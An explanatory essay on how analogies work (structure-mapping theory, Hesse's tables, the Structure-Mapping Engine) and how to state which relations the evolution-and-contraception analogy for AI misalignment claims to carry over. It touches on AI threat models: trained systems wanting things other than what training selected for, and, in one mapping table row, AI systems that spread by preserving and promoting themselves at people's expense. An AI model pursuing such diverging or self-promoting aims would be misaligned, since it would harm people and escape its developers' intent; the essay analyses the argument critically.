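# Stating which relations an analogy about AI claims to carry over

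## Analogies and the terms for their parts

An analogy compares two things, or two systems of things, and picks out ways they are alike. People use analogies to explain unfamiliar things, and also to argue that two cases that share some features may share another. Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often take this form because the systems are new and the cases people compare them with, such as biological evolution, animal breeding, child-rearing and contracts, are much better understood.

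One such argument is that evolution selected us for reproduction, yet we use contraception, so a trained AI may not want what its makers trained it for. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a longer version in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He argues that an observer of early humans would have seen them reproduce successfully, and more successfully as they grew cleverer, but would have learned very little about whether their descendants would invent birth control.

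The short version is easy to follow but hard to check, because it gives two facts about humans and a conclusion about AI without saying which feature of the human case is supposed to hold for AI as well. The claim might be that a process which selects for one result tends to produce desires for something else. Or it might be that human desires matched the result only in the environment they evolved in, and that AI systems will also face new environments. Or it might depend on humans having become able to invent contraceptives, in which case the argument applies only to AI systems far more capable than those now in training. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The analogy could even support the opposite conclusion. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum,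 points out that evolution kept changing what it selected for, whereas engineers training a picture classifier would keep their criterion constant. On that reading, the comparison suggests that AI systems will be more likely to do what their makers selected them for.

A modern chatbot runs on a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. A program sets the weights during *training*. It gives the network an example, measures the error in the output, nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This method is called *gradient descent*. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, describes the usual order of training. The network first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and then learns from examples that people have written of the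 answers they would like. After that, people compare pairs of its answers and say which they prefer, and a second model learns from their choices to score further answers. The score is a *reward signal*, a number that the training program uses to change the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward may simply record whether the final answer was right. *Deployment* is the period after training, when people use the system, usually with its weights fixed, on requests that may look unlike anything in the training data. Saying that the system "wants" its reward adds a claim to this account, in which the reward only changes the weights.

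### Source, target and what passes between them

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) supplied much of the vocabulary that cognitive scientists use for analogies. One of its main examples is the comparison of the atom to the solar system, which goes back to the physicist Ernest Rutherford. The *source*, which Gentner calls the base, is the familiar case that an analogy draws on, here the solar system. The *target* is the less understood case that the analogy is about, here the atom. In the contraception argument, the source is human evolution and the target is an AI system and its training.

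An *attribute* is a property of one thing, such as the sun's yellow color. A *relation* holds between two or more things, as when the sun attracts a planet. Gentner tells them apart by counting arguments, the slots to be filled in a statement. LARGE(x) has one slot, so being large is an attribute, while COLLIDE(x, y) has two, so colliding is a relation. A *higher-order relation* takes whole statements in its slots. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that the collision of x with y causes y to strike z. Similarly, the sun's attraction of a planet causes the planet to revolve around the sun.

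Counting slots doesn't always separate attributes from relations, because some attributes imply a comparison. A large star is large compared with other stars, so even LARGE(x) has an implicit second term. Gentner therefore counts a comparison as a relation only if it holds between things inside the case. Within the solar system, "the sun is larger than the planet" is a relation, and "the sun is large for a star" is an attribute. She adds that the notation should follow how people think about a situation, since logic alone would permit other ways of writing it. Two people can therefore describe the same source differently and draw different analogies from it. Descriptions of a target can differ too. One writer may treat "capable" as a property of an AI system, while another may mean "more capable than the people overseeing it", which is a relation and supports different arguments.

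A *correspondence* pairs one item in the source with one item in the target, such as the sun with the nucleus or a planet with an electron. A *mapping* is the full list of correspondences together with the relations that the speaker claims hold in both cases. A speaker who gives only the correspondences claims very little. For example, pairing the sun with the nucleus is not a testable claim about atoms until the speaker adds that each attracts whatever orbits it.

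A *candidate inference* is a statement about the target made by copying a relation from the source and swapping the names. The causal statement about the sun and the planet becomes "the nucleus's attracting the electron causes the electron to revolve around the nucleus". The copying is mechanical and can produce a falsehood. Physicists eventually gave up the picture of electrons travelling in planetary orbits. The encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) lists the checks that a candidate inference should pass. It has to be consistent with the correspondences, must not contradict existing knowledge of the target, and should bear on the reasoner's goal, if there is one, but an inference that passes all these checks can still be false.

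The contraception argument includes its full candidate inference but not the correspondences, so the listener has to guess, for instance, whether reproduction corresponds to the reward signal or to what the engineers hoped to get.

### The two-column table

In her 1966 book on models and analogies, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse laid out analogical arguments in a simple table, a format that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) still uses. The source gets one column and the target another, with corresponding features side by side. *Horizontal relations* run across the rows and are similarities or differences between source and target. *Vertical relations* run down a column and connect features within one case, often as cause and effect. In Hesse's example of sound and light, as Gentner retells it, the horizontal relations pair loudness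 with brightness and pitch with colour, while the vertical relations are the causal connections among the properties of sound and among the properties of light. People can notice a horizontal similarity while knowing almost nothing about the vertical relations. For example, according to the encyclopedia, they saw that echoes resemble reflections long before anyone had a detailed theory of either.

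The names for the rows go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote about positive and negative analogy in 1921. The *positive analogy* is the set of features known to hold in both source and target. The *negative analogy* is the set of features known to hold in one but not the other. It includes features that only the target has, which are easy to miss when one starts from the source and looks for matches. For example, engineers can make an exact copy of a trained network, but someone who starts from human evolution would have no reason to list that feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defines a *neutral analogy*, the set of source features that are not yet known to hold or fail in the target. The *hypothetical analogy* is the one neutral feature that, according to the argument's conclusion, does hold in the target.

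For example, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed in 1785 that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does and get their light from it. Several of them turn on an axis and so have day and night, some have moons, and all obey the same law of gravitation. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too have living inhabitants. The table below sets out the case for Mars. Reid conceded that the planets differ from the Earth in their distance from the sun and the time they take to orbit it. The row on water was added to illustrate a neutral feature.

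| Kind of row | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| Positive | gets its light from the sun | gets its light from the sun |
| Positive | has a moon | has moons |
| Positive | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| Positive | obeys the law of gravitation | obeys the law of gravitation |
| Negative | completes its orbit in one year | orbits farther out and takes nearly two years |
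| Neutral | has liquid water on its surface | unknown in 1785 |
| Hypothetical | supports life | may support life |

All of the entries concern horizontal relations. Reid says almost nothing about vertical relations, meaning how the features in the Earth column help make life possible there. He comes closest with the moons, which give light at night, but he does not argue that living things need it. If life on Earth depends on sunlight and liquid water, then the row about moons does not support the argument, and the row about water, which Reid could not have filled in, matters more than most of the others put together. Reid needed to know what life on Earth depends on more than he needed a longer list of similarities. Hesse's own conditions for an acceptable argument require this kind of causal knowledge.

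### What people use analogies for

Some analogies are only meant to *explain an idea*, and for that purpose they need not be evidence of anything. When Greenberg asks why the helpfulness of present chatbots should not reassure people, Soares answers with an analogy to food. A taste for sweet and fatty things led our ancestors to eat healthily in their surroundings, but the same taste leads people to eat badly now that fast food exists. The analogy explains the idea that a small deviation during training could become a large one later, and it succeeds if the listener understands that idea.

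Analogies also *suggest research*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks, emitting light as a fork emits sound. So they searched the spectra of glowing substances for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator, something that vibrates regularly about a resting point. Quantum theory later explained the spectra in an entirely different way. The analogy was wrong about atoms, but it gave physicists something definite to look for, and some discoveries came when the expectations based on it failed. It is worse when an analogy becomes entrenched and researchers keep producing data to fit it.

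*Supporting a conclusion* is the most demanding use of an analogy. Later in the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares counts the human case as empirical evidence about AI. He grants that natural selection and gradient descent are different processes, but says that natural selection is a kind of hill climbing (a process that improves a result step by step) and that it did produce creatures whose desires diverged from reproduction. This gives the listener the beginnings of a mapping, because it names a feature that both processes have. The listener can then ask whether hill climbing caused the gap between reproduction and human desires, or whether something peculiar to natural selection did.

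When a comparison serves one of these purposes well, people may trust it for another. Reid noted that people in every language speak of weighing motives, and he thought the likeness between a balance and a person deliberating was one of the strongest to be found between matter and mind. Some philosophers argued from it that a person with equal motives on both sides cannot decide, because a balance with equal weights cannot tip. Some medieval schoolmen held that a hungry ass between two equally inviting bundles of hay would have to stand there and starve. Reid did not object to the figure of speech, but he judged the analogy "too weak to support any argument", because dead, inactive matter is very unlike an active thinking being. In Hesse's terms, he was pointing to a difference that affects the vertical relation, since the fact that weights move a balance does not show that motives move a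 person in the same way.

### "Worth investigating" and "probable to some degree"

People who argue from an analogy often say that it makes their conclusion plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "plausible". It can mean that there is enough reason to take a hypothesis seriously and investigate it, a standard that the hypothesis either meets or doesn't. It can also mean that the hypothesis has some degree of probability, which evidence may raise or lower.

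A discovery in pharmacology illustrates the pass mark. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann was testing whether synthetic compounds similar in structure to morphine could relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He thought it might share morphine's narcotic effects too. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans showed that it was an effective painkiller. The similarities in structure and in the effect on mice were reason enough to run the next experiment, and nobody had to estimate its chance of success first.

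A claim that the conclusion is probable needs more support. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant. Anyone who reasons this way also has to count the differences and allow for what nobody knows. Later readers disagreed on these points about Reid's argument about the planets. Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, found it "not unplausible" because it concludes only that the planets may have life. Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the other properties that might matter. They could both be right if Stebbing was judging whether the idea deserves attention and Mill was judging how much anyone should believe it.

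In a letter of 1860, Charles Darwin wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what naturalists knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then tested the hypothesis by asking whether it explained a large number of facts, and he thought it did. Some historians dispute this account of his reasoning, but it is sensible to treat an analogy as a reason to consider a hypothesis and then rely mostly on other evidence to support it.

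A similarity that could well be connected with a conclusion is usually enough to show that the conclusion is worth investigating, provided that nothing obvious rules it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, internal inconsistency, conflict with accepted theory or a clearly superior rival analogy might rule it out. Even an unlikely hypothesis can be worth checking if it is easy to test or if its truth would have very bad consequences, though neither makes it more likely. Showing that a conclusion is probable requires a reason to think that the vertical relation in the source also holds in the target, and an explanation of why the known differences don't undermine the inference.

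The word "may" in the contraception argument covers both claims. If it means only that researchers should check whether trained systems keep to their makers' aims in situations unlike training, a fairly loose comparison with human evolution is enough. Soares goes much further and predicts, in Clearer Thinking, that building superhuman AI anytime soon, with anything like present methods, "would be a death sentence". He supports this prediction with evolution, theoretical arguments about gradient descent, and the ways current systems already misbehave.

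## How structure-mapping theory selects relations

Nobody who compares an atom to the solar system means to carry over all of its features, which include a yellow sun, an asteroid belt and an inhabited planet. Hearers usually pick out the intended features without instructions. Gentner's structure-mapping theory gives rules that would lead them to those features, and a writer can deliberately apply the same rules when stating an analogy.

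In Gentner's account, an analogy does not get better as its two sides share more features, though a comparison between things of the same kind roughly does. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Adding that both tend to be cylindrical would not improve the analogy, and a difference in shape does not weaken it. The point is clearer in arithmetic, where 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and also as 200 is to 400. The second comparison is just as good as the first, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because all that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first.

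### The rules

The rules start from a description of the source as a set of objects, attributes and relations.

1. Pair the objects in the source with objects in the target. The sun goes with the nucleus and the planet with the electron.
2. Discard the attributes. The sun is yellow, but the analogy makes no claim about the color of the nucleus.
3. Try to keep the relations. The planet revolves around the sun, so the electron revolves around the nucleus.
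4. In choosing which relations to keep, prefer those that belong to a connected system, in which higher-order relations such as "causes" tie the others together. This preference is *systematicity*.

The order isn't strict. A hearer who doesn't know which objects go together can often work it out from the relations.

Structure-mapping theory selects relations mainly by systematicity, a preference for relations that are connected to one another. Gentner's example is "heat is like water", used to explain why a warm house loses heat in cold weather. Suppose the hearer knows that a vessel holds water and has a lid on top, and also that puncturing a vessel of water causes the water to flow out. Either piece of knowledge could carry over, with heat in place of water, the house in place of the vessel and the roof in place of the lid, but the one about the puncture is obviously the point of the comparison.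 A rule that favored causes would select it, but would be too narrow, since analogies also carry over mathematical and spatial relations. Systematicity is more general, and selects it because "causes" connects two whole statements, that the vessel is punctured and that the water flows out.

The rules therefore depend only on the form of the description, and they work the same way whether the resulting statement about the target is true, false or absurd. Gentner intended this, because an analogy could never give hearers new information if they could interpret it only in ways they already found plausible.

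Later versions of the theory add constraints on the pairing. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate two of them with the sentences "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." *Parallel connectivity* means that if two relations correspond, the things they relate must also correspond, in the same order. Matching the two chases therefore pairs Fido with Fluffy, and Fluffy with Squeaky. *One-to-one correspondence* means that each item can match at most one item on the other side, so Fluffy in the first sentence cannot also match Fluffy in the second, even though they are the same animal. The contraception argument breaks this constraint if "reproduction" stands for the reward signal in one sentence and for the engineers' hopes in the next.

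Sometimes an item in an analogy seems to need two partners. In baseball, National League pitchers used to bat for themselves, while the American League had a designated hitter who batted in the pitcher's place. A National League pitcher therefore resembled both an American League pitcher and a designated hitter. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) recommends treating such a case as two analogies, one about defense and one about offense, each with its own consistent pairing. This is also good advice for arguments about AI, because it stops a writer from taking a premise from one mapping and a conclusion from the other.

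The remaining constraint is that matching relations must be identical. If similarity were enough, one would have to define similarity between relations, then between their components, and so on without end. The concepts must be identical, but the words need not be, and people may have to find a more abstract concept before two relations match. For example, Gentner and Forbus compare a dog racing around after a cat with Mary repeatedly texting Fred, and both can count as pursuing. Moving to a more abstract concept deserves some suspicion in an argument. Natural selection changes which variants are common in a population, while gradient descent adjusts the weights of a single network. Someone who writes "selects" for both has already assumed that the two processes share the relevant relation.

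### Why "more massive than" carries over and "hotter than" does not

The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet. Both relations hold between the same two objects and have two slots, so the first three rules apply equally to both. But people who hear that the atom is like the solar system infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, and not that it is hotter.

Gentner explains the difference by listing the relations that belong together in the solar system:

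- DISTANCE(sun, planet)
- ATTRACTIVE FORCE(sun, planet)
- REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun)
- MORE MASSIVE THAN(sun, planet)

A change in one of these affects others. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow, other things being equal. If the planet were the more massive body, the sun would revolve around the planet. The connections come from the equations for the force between the two bodies:

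F = G mₛmₚ / R² = mₚaₚ = mₛaₛ

Here mₛ and mₚ are the masses of the sun and the planet, R is the distance between them, G is the gravitational constant, and aₛ and aₚ are their accelerations toward each other. The last two terms are equal, so aₚ/aₛ = mₛ/mₚ, and the lighter body accelerates more. The sun is about 333,000 times as massive as the Earth, so the Earth accelerates about 333,000 times as much as the sun does and therefore does nearly all the moving. Temperature does not appear in the equations, so cooling the sun to the Earth's temperature would not change the orbit if the sun's mass stayed the same.

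The equations for the atom have the same form:

F = k qₙqₑ / R² = mₑaₑ = mₙaₙ

Here qₙ and qₑ are the sizes of the electric charges on the nucleus and the electron, and k is a constant. The nucleus of a hydrogen atom is about 1,800 times as massive as the electron, so again the lighter body accelerates more. The analogy carries over "more massive than" but not "hotter than", because only the first belongs to this system of relations. Hearers don't need to know the equations. According to Gentner, a vague sense that force, mass and motion depend on one another is often enough.

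Writing out both lines also shows a difference that the sentence "the atom is like the solar system" leaves out. Mass determines how much each body accelerates in both systems, but it helps set the strength of the force only in the solar system, since the force in the atom depends on charge. A person who carried over "the greater the masses, the stronger the attraction" would be wrong about atoms, even though that relation is as well connected as the others.

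### Analogy and three other kinds of comparison

Rules that sort attributes from relations can also sort comparisons. Gentner distinguishes the following kinds by what the two sides share.

| Kind | Attributes shared | Relations shared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | many | many | Another star system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | few | many | The atom is like the solar system |
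| Abstraction | few | many | The atom is a central force system |
| Mere appearance | many | few | A sunflower looks like the sun |

Literal similarity gradually becomes analogy as the two things compared share fewer attributes. Literal similarity is easy to notice, but Gentner thinks it is a poor guide to causes, because two very similar things share so many features that it is hard to tell which ones matter. An analogy between unlike things leaves fewer shared features to consider. By the same reasoning, comparing a chatbot with its next version may allow good predictions without showing what the behavior depends on.

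Vivid details can make mere appearance hard to tell from analogy. Falkenhainer and colleagues used a story in which Karla, a hawk, gives a hunter some of her feathers for his arrows, and he then promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In an analogous story, a small country sells computers to a neighbor that has attacked it, and the neighbor promises not to attack again. In another story, which shares mainly surface details with Karla's, an eagle gives tail feathers to a sportsman, who later kills her with a bolt fitted with them. When their program looked for connected relations, it scored the country story above the eagle story, 22.4 to 16.8. When it counted mostly attributes and simple relations, it scored the eagle story higher, 7.7 to 6.4.

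An abstraction makes a different claim from an analogy even when both lead to the same statements about the target. A *central force system* is one in which a central object attracts a less massive peripheral object, which revolves around it. This description doesn't mention specific objects such as the sun or planets, so all of it is meant to apply to the target. Someone who calls the atom a central force system is therefore committed to every statement in the description, while someone who says the atom is like the solar system is committed to only some statements about the solar system, and the hearer has to work out which. Pointing out that the nucleus isn't yellow doesn't refute the analogy. If electrons don't revolve around the nucleus, the abstraction is false as stated, but a defender of the analogy can still defend the remaining relations.

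The evidence differs too, since one can check whether an atom is a central force system by studying atoms, without knowing any astronomy. Soares's remark that natural selection is a kind of hill climbing is a step from analogy to abstraction. One can check whether gradient descent is also hill climbing by studying gradient descent, without knowing any biology. But the term "hill climbing" doesn't include the claim that the process tends to produce creatures with desires of their own that diverge from the result. Anyone who wants to make that claim part of the general law has to defend it for hill climbing in general. Otherwise, the claim still depends on the comparison with humans.

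### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer and colleagues built the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that carries out the theory. Their simplest example compares a flow of water with a flow of heat. In the source, a pipe joins a beaker to a vial, and water flows through it because the pressure in the beaker is greater. In the target, a metal bar joins some hot coffee to an ice cube, and heat flows along it. The description of the target includes the flow and the difference in temperature but does not connect them. The descriptions also include the distracting facts that the beaker is wider than the vial and that the water and the coffee are both liquids with flat tops.

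The program first finds *local matches*. It pairs statements that use the same relation, then pairs the items that fill their slots. As an exception to the identity rule, different quantities, such as pressure and temperature, can be paired if the relations that contain them match. This produces 14 possible pairings, some of which contradict one another. For example, "the coffee is hotter than the ice cube" matches both "the pressure is greater in the beaker" and "the beaker is wider".

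The program then forms *consistent combinations*. It rejects any combination that breaks one-to-one correspondence or parallel connectivity and merges the rest into sets that are as large as possible. This leaves three interpretations. One matches pressure with temperature and the flow of water with the flow of heat. Another matches width with temperature. The third pairs only the water with the coffee, because both are liquids with flat tops.

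The program then draws *candidate inferences* by looking for source statements that connect to the matched ones but are missing from the target. Under the interpretation based on pressure, it copies the causal statement and concludes that the difference in temperature causes the flow of heat. The other two interpretations yield no inferences. If a copied statement mentions something with no partner in the target, the program inserts a placeholder for it. In a related example, a heat-flow theory copied from water flow had a placeholder where the pipe had been, standing for a path for the heat that the program had not yet identified. Physicists once supposed, similarly, that light needed a medium, the ether, because other waves have one. An argument about AI can also acquire a placeholder. If the source relation mentions a desire, the copied relation implies that the AI system has something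 corresponding to it, and the writer still has to show that it does.

The last step is the *score*. The three interpretations get 6.99, 3.94 and 2.44, with the one based on pressure on top.

A simplified calculation shows how the score rewards connected relations. Each matched relation gets 0.5 points and passes 80% of its total down to each of the things in its slots. SME uses the same two numbers, but it combines the points by a rule that never takes a match above 1, whereas this example adds them. Suppose one mapping between the solar system and the atom matches the statement that attraction causes revolution, which contains three relations, and another mapping matches three unconnected relations.

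| Matched item | Connected mapping | Unconnected mapping |
|---|---|---|
| CAUSE | 0.50 | not matched |
| ATTRACTS | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | 0.50 |
| REVOLVES AROUND | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | 0.50 |
| MORE MASSIVE THAN | not matched | 0.50 |
| sun with nucleus | 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44 | 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 1.20 |
| planet with electron | 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44 | 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 1.20 |
| Total | 5.18 | 3.90 |

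Each mapping has three relations and two pairs of objects, but the connected one scores higher because CAUSE passes points down to the relations inside it. The score would be the same if the causal statement were false, so a writer could raise any analogy's score by adding the same invented cause to both descriptions.

For the analogy between the solar system and the atom, SME gives the standard interpretation a score of 6.03. An interpretation that matches the sun's higher temperature with the nucleus's greater mass gets 4.04, and one that matches the sun's mass with the electron's gets 1.87. The highest-scoring interpretation leads to the inference that the difference in mass, together with the attraction, causes the electron to revolve around the nucleus. But the description of the solar system also includes the statement that gravity between the two masses causes the attraction. Copying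 that statement by the same rule produces the false claim that gravity holds the electron to the nucleus. The score applies to the mapping as a whole and doesn't show which of its inferences are sound.

### A faster way to find mappings

In the worst case, the work the 1989 program does to find the best combination grows as the factorial of the descriptions' size, so later versions of SME build a few good mappings greedily, adding the best remaining cluster of matches at each step. Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026) present a faster method, Structure-Mapping with Tight Bounds (SMTB), which pairs one item at a time. Before each choice, it estimates the most that each available pairing could still contribute to the score. Adding up all the matches that a pairing might support would exaggerate its value, because some of them exclude others. In one example, one pairing appears to be worth 4/3 and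 another 1. But half of the matches behind the 4/3 are incompatible with the other half, so the tighter estimate is 2/3 and the program chooses the second pairing.

Weitekamp and MacLellan ran SMTB and the fourth version of SME on 5,845 pairs of descriptions from earlier research. SMTB was 5 to 15 times as fast, and in the collections with deeply nested descriptions it found mappings with about 50% more mutually consistent correspondences. On small problems the two did about equally well. The estimates guide the search but don't guarantee that the final mapping is the best one possible. The running-time guarantee the paper mentions applies to CORGI, a separate pattern-matching algorithm from the same project.

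SMTB also departs from the theory by rewarding connections between relations without giving extra credit to higher-order ones. Weitekamp and MacLellan argue that the order of a relation often depends only on notation, since the same knowledge can be written in nested or flat form. They also found that a strict preference for nested structure can rule out an obvious match. For example, 4x + 1 = 3² and 4x + 1 = 9 differ only on the right-hand side, but SME cannot match the two equations as wholes because the 3 and the 2 have no counterparts. On large problems, SMTB outscored SME even under SME's own scoring formula. This suggests that a preference for connected systems may be enough to find good mappings. Someone writing out an analogy by hand therefore needs to connect each relation to the conclusion, and adding layers of brackets does not do this by itself.

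### Systematic analogies with bad conclusions

The most serious criticism of systematicity is directed at its use as a standard for good arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, greater systematicity is neither sufficient nor necessary for a more plausible inference.

To show that it isn't sufficient, the encyclopedia uses an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The example compares the relation "has the same color as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" among line segments, which means having the same length. The two relations match perfectly in form. Each holds between any item and itself, holds in both directions if it holds in one, and holds between a and c if it holds between a and b and between b and c. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody should conclude that congruent line segments do, because the matching properties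 have nothing to do with why swans gather.

The requirement that matched relations be identical may or may not block this analogy, depending on how someone writes the relations. The two aren't identical as first written, but they can be rewritten as "the color of x equals the color of y" and "the length of x equals the length of y". Both then use the relation "equals", and SME allows color to correspond to length just as it allows pressure to correspond to temperature.

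One argument that an analogy need not be more systematic to be stronger comes from the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars today is very cold, like Antarctica, but about 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer. The analogy between Antarctica and ancient Mars is less systematic because it leaves out the freezing temperatures. Yet ancient Mars was the more likely place for life, because cold hinders life. The match in temperature gives the analogy with present-day Mars a higher score even though it weakens the argument, because systematicity doesn't measure whether a relation supports the conclusion or counts against it.

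Discarding attributes can also be a mistake. Archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru and interpreted them as signs of ownership, because present-day potters there use such marks to tell their pots apart when several potters share a kiln. If the ancient and modern marks didn't look alike, there would be no reason to connect them.

Defenders of the theory can reply that it mainly describes how people interpret analogies. Some evidence supports this, since people who explain comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" mention mostly relations. Gentner wrote in 1983 that accepting an analogy is separate from interpreting it, and Falkenhainer and colleagues say that SME's score does not measure validity or usefulness. In a 1997 article, Gentner and Markman call candidate inferences "only guesses" and describe how the astronomer Johannes Kepler tested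 his own. Kepler compared the power by which the sun moves the planets to light, which also acts at a distance. He then asked whether this power could be eclipsed, as light can. He decided that it could not and concluded that the power and light must be different things, but he kept the rest of the analogy.

The reply is fair to the theory, but anyone who wants to use an analogy as evidence still needs a way to evaluate its inferences. Forbus, Gentner and Wu (1997) acknowledged in *Towards a Computational Model of Evaluating and Using Analogical Inferences* that existing programs generated inferences without specifying how to evaluate them, and proposed ways to begin doing so. A purely structural evaluation would still need outside knowledge to establish that cold is bad for microbes. The philosopher Paul Bartha avoids the problem by starting from the vertical relations in the source rather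 than from overall similarity.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the multiconstraint theory of psychologist Keith Holyoak and philosopher Paul Thagard holds that people consider the purpose of an analogy and how alike the paired items are in meaning, as well as structure. These two added constraints act as pressures rather than strict rules. Holyoak and Thagard's program ACME gives each possible pairing an initial strength based on purpose and meaning, then repeatedly adjusts the strengths until the pairings fit together. Falkenhainer and colleagues had objected to an earlier account of Holyoak's, which relied on goals alone, because people can understand an analogy without having a problem to solve. That is a good reason to keep purpose out of a general theory of interpretation, but it is a weaker reason when the analogy is used in an argument, because the conclusion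 supplies the purpose and every relation should bear on it.

### Writing the relations down

For an argument about AI, the practical rule is to write each claimed relation as a predicate with named arguments, and then to name the higher-order relation that connects it to the conclusion. "Humans turned out misaligned" becomes MISALIGNED(humans), which has only one slot and is therefore an attribute. The writer has to say what failed to match what, for instance DIFFER(human desires, reproduction). The next step is to say what produced the difference, and the contraception argument allows at least two answers:

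- CAUSE[SELECTS FOR(natural selection, reproduction), DIFFER(human desires, reproduction)]
- CAUSE[REPLACE(modern surroundings, ancestral surroundings), DIFFER(human desires, reproduction)]

If selection itself caused the difference, then copying the relation to AI suggests that, even during training, the system's aims will differ from what training selects for. If the new surroundings caused it, the difference should appear only when the system encounters situations unlike those in training.

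The connecting relation can also be PREVENT. The writer should say so when it is, because a plain list doesn't show which similarities support the conclusion and which work against it. Some similarities have no connection to the conclusion. For example, natural selection and gradient descent both proceed by a very large number of small steps. If the writer can't say how that similarity leads to the conclusion, the writer should leave it out.

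## Choosing what corresponds to what in the evolution analogy

To turn a relation such as SELECTS FOR(natural selection, reproduction) into a claim about AI, someone has to replace both names with items from AI. The sentence "training an AI is like evolution" doesn't specify those items, and people choose them in at least four ways. In the table, an arrow connects each item in evolution to the corresponding item in AI.

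| Mapping | What shapes the result | What carries the result | What happens in a lifetime | Candidate inference about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | natural selection → gradient descent | genome → weights | a person's life → the system in use, with its weights fixed | The system will want things that went along with low error in training, and not low error itself |
| Genome as code | evolution → the engineers, or the AI industry | genome → training code | learning from birth to adulthood → training | The system will want what its rewards and training data taught it to want, which may not be what the engineers had in mind |
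| Breeder | animal breeder → developer | the breed's genes → weights | life in surroundings the breeder chose → work on tasks the developer chose | The system will behave as the developer selected it to, at least in situations like those in training |
| Market | natural selection → competition among companies and states | inherited traits → designs, code and weights that later systems reuse | survival and reproduction → adoption and copying | The systems that spread will tend to preserve and promote themselves at people's expense |

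### Natural selection as gradient descent

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the gradient-descent mapping and then argues against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn to do roughly any intellectual work that people can. His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An *inner algorithm* takes the screen as input and chooses moves. An *outer algorithm*, probably gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it tends to play better. Human evolution has the same two layers. The brain runs the inner algorithm, and natural selection is the outer algorithm, which edits the inner one through the genome.

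Natural selection and gradient descent are both kinds of hill climbing, and neither needs anyone to understand the result. If human desires diverged from reproduction because hill climbing checks only results, not motives, then gradient descent should produce a similar gap. A trained system would want various things that accompanied low error during training, and would keep wanting them even where they no longer accompanied low error.

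The contraception argument normally relies on this mapping, which leaves out the engineers' intentions because natural selection has none. The mapping also leaves out the difference in how the two processes make changes, although the two processes are provably related mathematically under certain assumptions.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two fictional characters, the pessimist Doomimir offers human evolution as empirical evidence that current ways of aligning AI with people's wishes will fail. Simplicia replies that she had expected evidence about AI, not the same analogy to an unrelated field. Her complaint is fair until Doomimir states what in evolution corresponds to what in AI and defends those choices.

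Byrnes's own objection is different. He defines the analogy he rejects by three features:

1. *Outer and inner.* People write and run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which automatically searches for an inner one.
2. *Outer as lead designer.* The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, and the people who ran it can't tell how the result works.
3. *Inner as AGI.* The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself and can answer a question without the outer one. Similarly, a person facing a hard question doesn't need to have several generations of descendants first.

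Byrnes predicts that nobody will build AGI in a way that has all three features, but he thinks the method may well have two. The outer algorithm might not be the lead designer, and might only tune a few settings, such as the number of layers, in a design that people wrote and understand. Or the inner algorithm might not be the AGI by itself. In that case, learning never stops, and what the system learns in the first half of working on a problem is essential to the second half, which is how he thinks human learning works.

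Byrnes's reasons mostly concern engineering. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than running an automated search over body plans. Automated search suits algorithms that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as one that labels pictures, whereas learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles and can take weeks to run on a supercomputer cluster. If each trial took months, programmers would look at the result, form a hypothesis about what went wrong and change the code, rather than wait for a blind search to make its next small edit. Byrnes also expects a learning algorithm that people wrote to run much faster than the same algorithm running inside a neural network, because programmers can optimize code they understand for the hardware.

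He wrote that the strongest evidence against his view would be gradient descent producing a system that already knows a great deal and can also extend its knowledge indefinitely with its weights fixed. In that case, he said, the evolution analogy might be acceptable. He doubted this would happen, partly because a system that already knows what is in a textbook would gain little from learning how to learn from one. AI has moved in that direction since 2021. Current chatbots start a conversation with broad knowledge from training, and they can work through unfamiliar documents and long problems without changing their weights. This weakens his forecast, though a system that starts out knowing so much is still quite unlike a newborn human.

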